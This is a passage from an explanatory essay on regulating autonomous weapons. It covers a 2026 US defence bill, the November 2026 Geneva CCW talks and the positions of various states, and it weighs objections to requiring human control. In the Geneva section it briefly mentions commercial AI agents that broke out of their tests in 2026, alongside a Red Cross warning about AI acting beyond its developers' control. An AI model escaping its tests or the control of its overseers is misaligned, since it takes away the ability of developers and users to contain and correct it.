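The surveillance provision would forbid the military to use AI to track constitutionally protected groups or individuals in the United States. Arms Control Today calls it less specific than other Democratic proposals. It's unclear whether the provision would stop an agency from analysing the movements of ten million people if the agency was not looking for a protected group.

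The committee wants a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses are especially useful because they are more common than wrongful strikes and the people involved are alive to explain what happened. The military would also have to report incidents involving autonomous weapons to Congress. Another section would require the Pentagon to assess whether AI is eroding soldiers' essential skills.

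None of this was law in the summer of 2026. The bill had not reached the Senate floor when NOTUS reported on it, and Arms Control Today called its path through Congress uncertain. The House committee's version, approved on 5 June, would mostly direct the Pentagon to consider the same issues when it revises the directive, and would leave more to the department's judgement.

Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 directive at the Pentagon and co-wrote the aircraft experiments on automation bias, told NOTUS that Congress could make a difference by writing the human's central role into law. He is less worried about the directive's revision, because he expects the military to want reliable weapons. A defence official told NOTUS that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop". The directive has never required a human in the loop, so if officials believe in that rule,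 there is a good argument for putting it in a statute.

### The Geneva conference of November 2026

At a meeting in Geneva from 16 to 21 November, the member states of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to spend two years developing an instrument on autonomous weapons, without deciding whether it would be legally binding. According to Anews, a group of governmental experts will recommend whether to make it a binding protocol. ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026) describes the agreement as the opening of formal negotiations, but the states could not agree on the word "negotiate".

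Most countries wanted a treaty. Løvold's *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (2026) reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 to draft a protocol. Peru's ambassador then suggested a slower timetable ending in 2028. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a United Nations resolution that the Red Cross reads as a call to negotiate. About 100 backed binding rules at the conference, according to Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026). The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counts 130 supporters and about a dozen opponents, according to Edwards's *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (2026). Countries can vote for a resolution without accepting a deadline, which may explain part of the difference between the vote and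 these counts.

Supporters gave several reasons. The UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, argued that machines cannot make the complex judgements the law requires and that nobody can hold an object accountable, according to Common Dreams' *UN Secretary-General Urges Global Mechanism to Address Threat of 'Killer Robots'*. WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) reports that Georgia Haines, a legal adviser at the Red Cross, doubts that a weapon could tell a soldier who is still fighting from one who is wounded or wants to surrender. The Red Cross also raised the popular fear directly, warning in a statement quoted by ABC Color that AI systems were showing the potential to act beyond the control of the people who develop, test or use them. That warning fits the commercial agents that broke out of their tests in 2026 better than any weapon known to be in service.

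The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules. Washington proposed five years of work on a non-binding text. According to Actualno's Bulgarian summary of the Edwards article, Washington argues in its paper that existing law applies, that states can update non-binding rules faster, and that a treaty would create separate rules for the countries that ratified it. Washington also argues that nobody has shown autonomous weapons to be inherently indiscriminate, and that autonomy can reduce the risk to civilians.

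Russia's objections shaped the final wording. According to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, the draft at about two in the morning called for states to negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, they were only to "elaborate" one, and the prohibitions and restrictions had disappeared. The head of Russia's delegation reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. Løvold favours a treaty, but the conference's president also said some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

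All 128 member states have to agree, so any one of them can also block a binding protocol in 2028. Supporters could negotiate elsewhere, as countries did with the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines. They would probably finish sooner and get stricter rules, but without several of the countries most likely to build the weapons. Such a treaty might still have some effect on countries that don't join. The United States never ratified the landmine treaty, yet over time it stopped deploying the mines and reduced its stockpile, according to WGCU.

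### Objections to human control

Critics point out that an operator cannot abort an attack through a jammed radio link. Designers could make a drone break off its attack whenever it loses contact, but then an enemy could stop every such drone with a jammer. A better rule would let a drone that loses contact continue only against a target that a person had already approved, or within an area so limited that the commander could foresee what was there. Supporters of this rule should admit that an army following it would lose some drones and miss some targets.

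The need for speed is a good argument against requiring human approval of every shot, but a weaker one against requiring meaningful human control. A ship's crew can exercise that control when they switch on the Phalanx, if they understand the system and no civilian aircraft are nearby. The Patriot crew in 2003 lacked that understanding of their system, and there were other aircraft in the area.

The complaint that nobody could verify compliance is harder to answer. An inspector can count missile silos, but once the inspector leaves, an army could change the setting that makes a drone wait for approval. Logs might help with disputed strikes. An army could publish a digital fingerprint of each day's log, a short code that would no longer match if anyone edited the record, and later show the log to an investigator. This would reveal tampering, but it would not force a government to hand over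 the log or prove that the log was complete. A ban on weapons that target people would be easier to check than a required level of human judgement, because a pattern of dead soldiers and drones without antennas would at least raise suspicion, while wreckage would not show how much judgement a person had used.

Unverifiable rules can still be worth having. The 1995 protocol against blinding lasers has no inspection system, and no army has used such lasers widely. This is weak evidence that the protocol worked, though, because most armies may not have wanted these lasers much, whereas they clearly want autonomous drones.

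The claim that existing law suffices is partly right. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the law of armed conflict already requires attackers to distinguish civilians from fighters, avoid disproportionate harm and take feasible precautions. If the UN-backed mission is right about Minab, the strike on the school broke rules that the United States had already accepted, and a new treaty on autonomous weapons would not have covered it.

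The existing rules are general and do not specify how large an area a commander may let a drone search, how much she must know about its errors, or whether it may pick out people by their appearance. Careful lawyers could disagree about each of these questions, and a commander in a hurry can choose the more convenient answer. A specific protocol could settle some of them before the weapon is used.

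The American argument about civilians doesn't conflict with that. Autonomous functions can probably spare civilians in some cases, for example by steering a missile more accurately, and a treaty could permit those uses while banning weapons that target people. Washington's argument about flexibility would be more persuasive if it had proposed a quick non-binding text, but its five-year timetable is longer than the two years Peru's ambassador allowed for a draft treaty.
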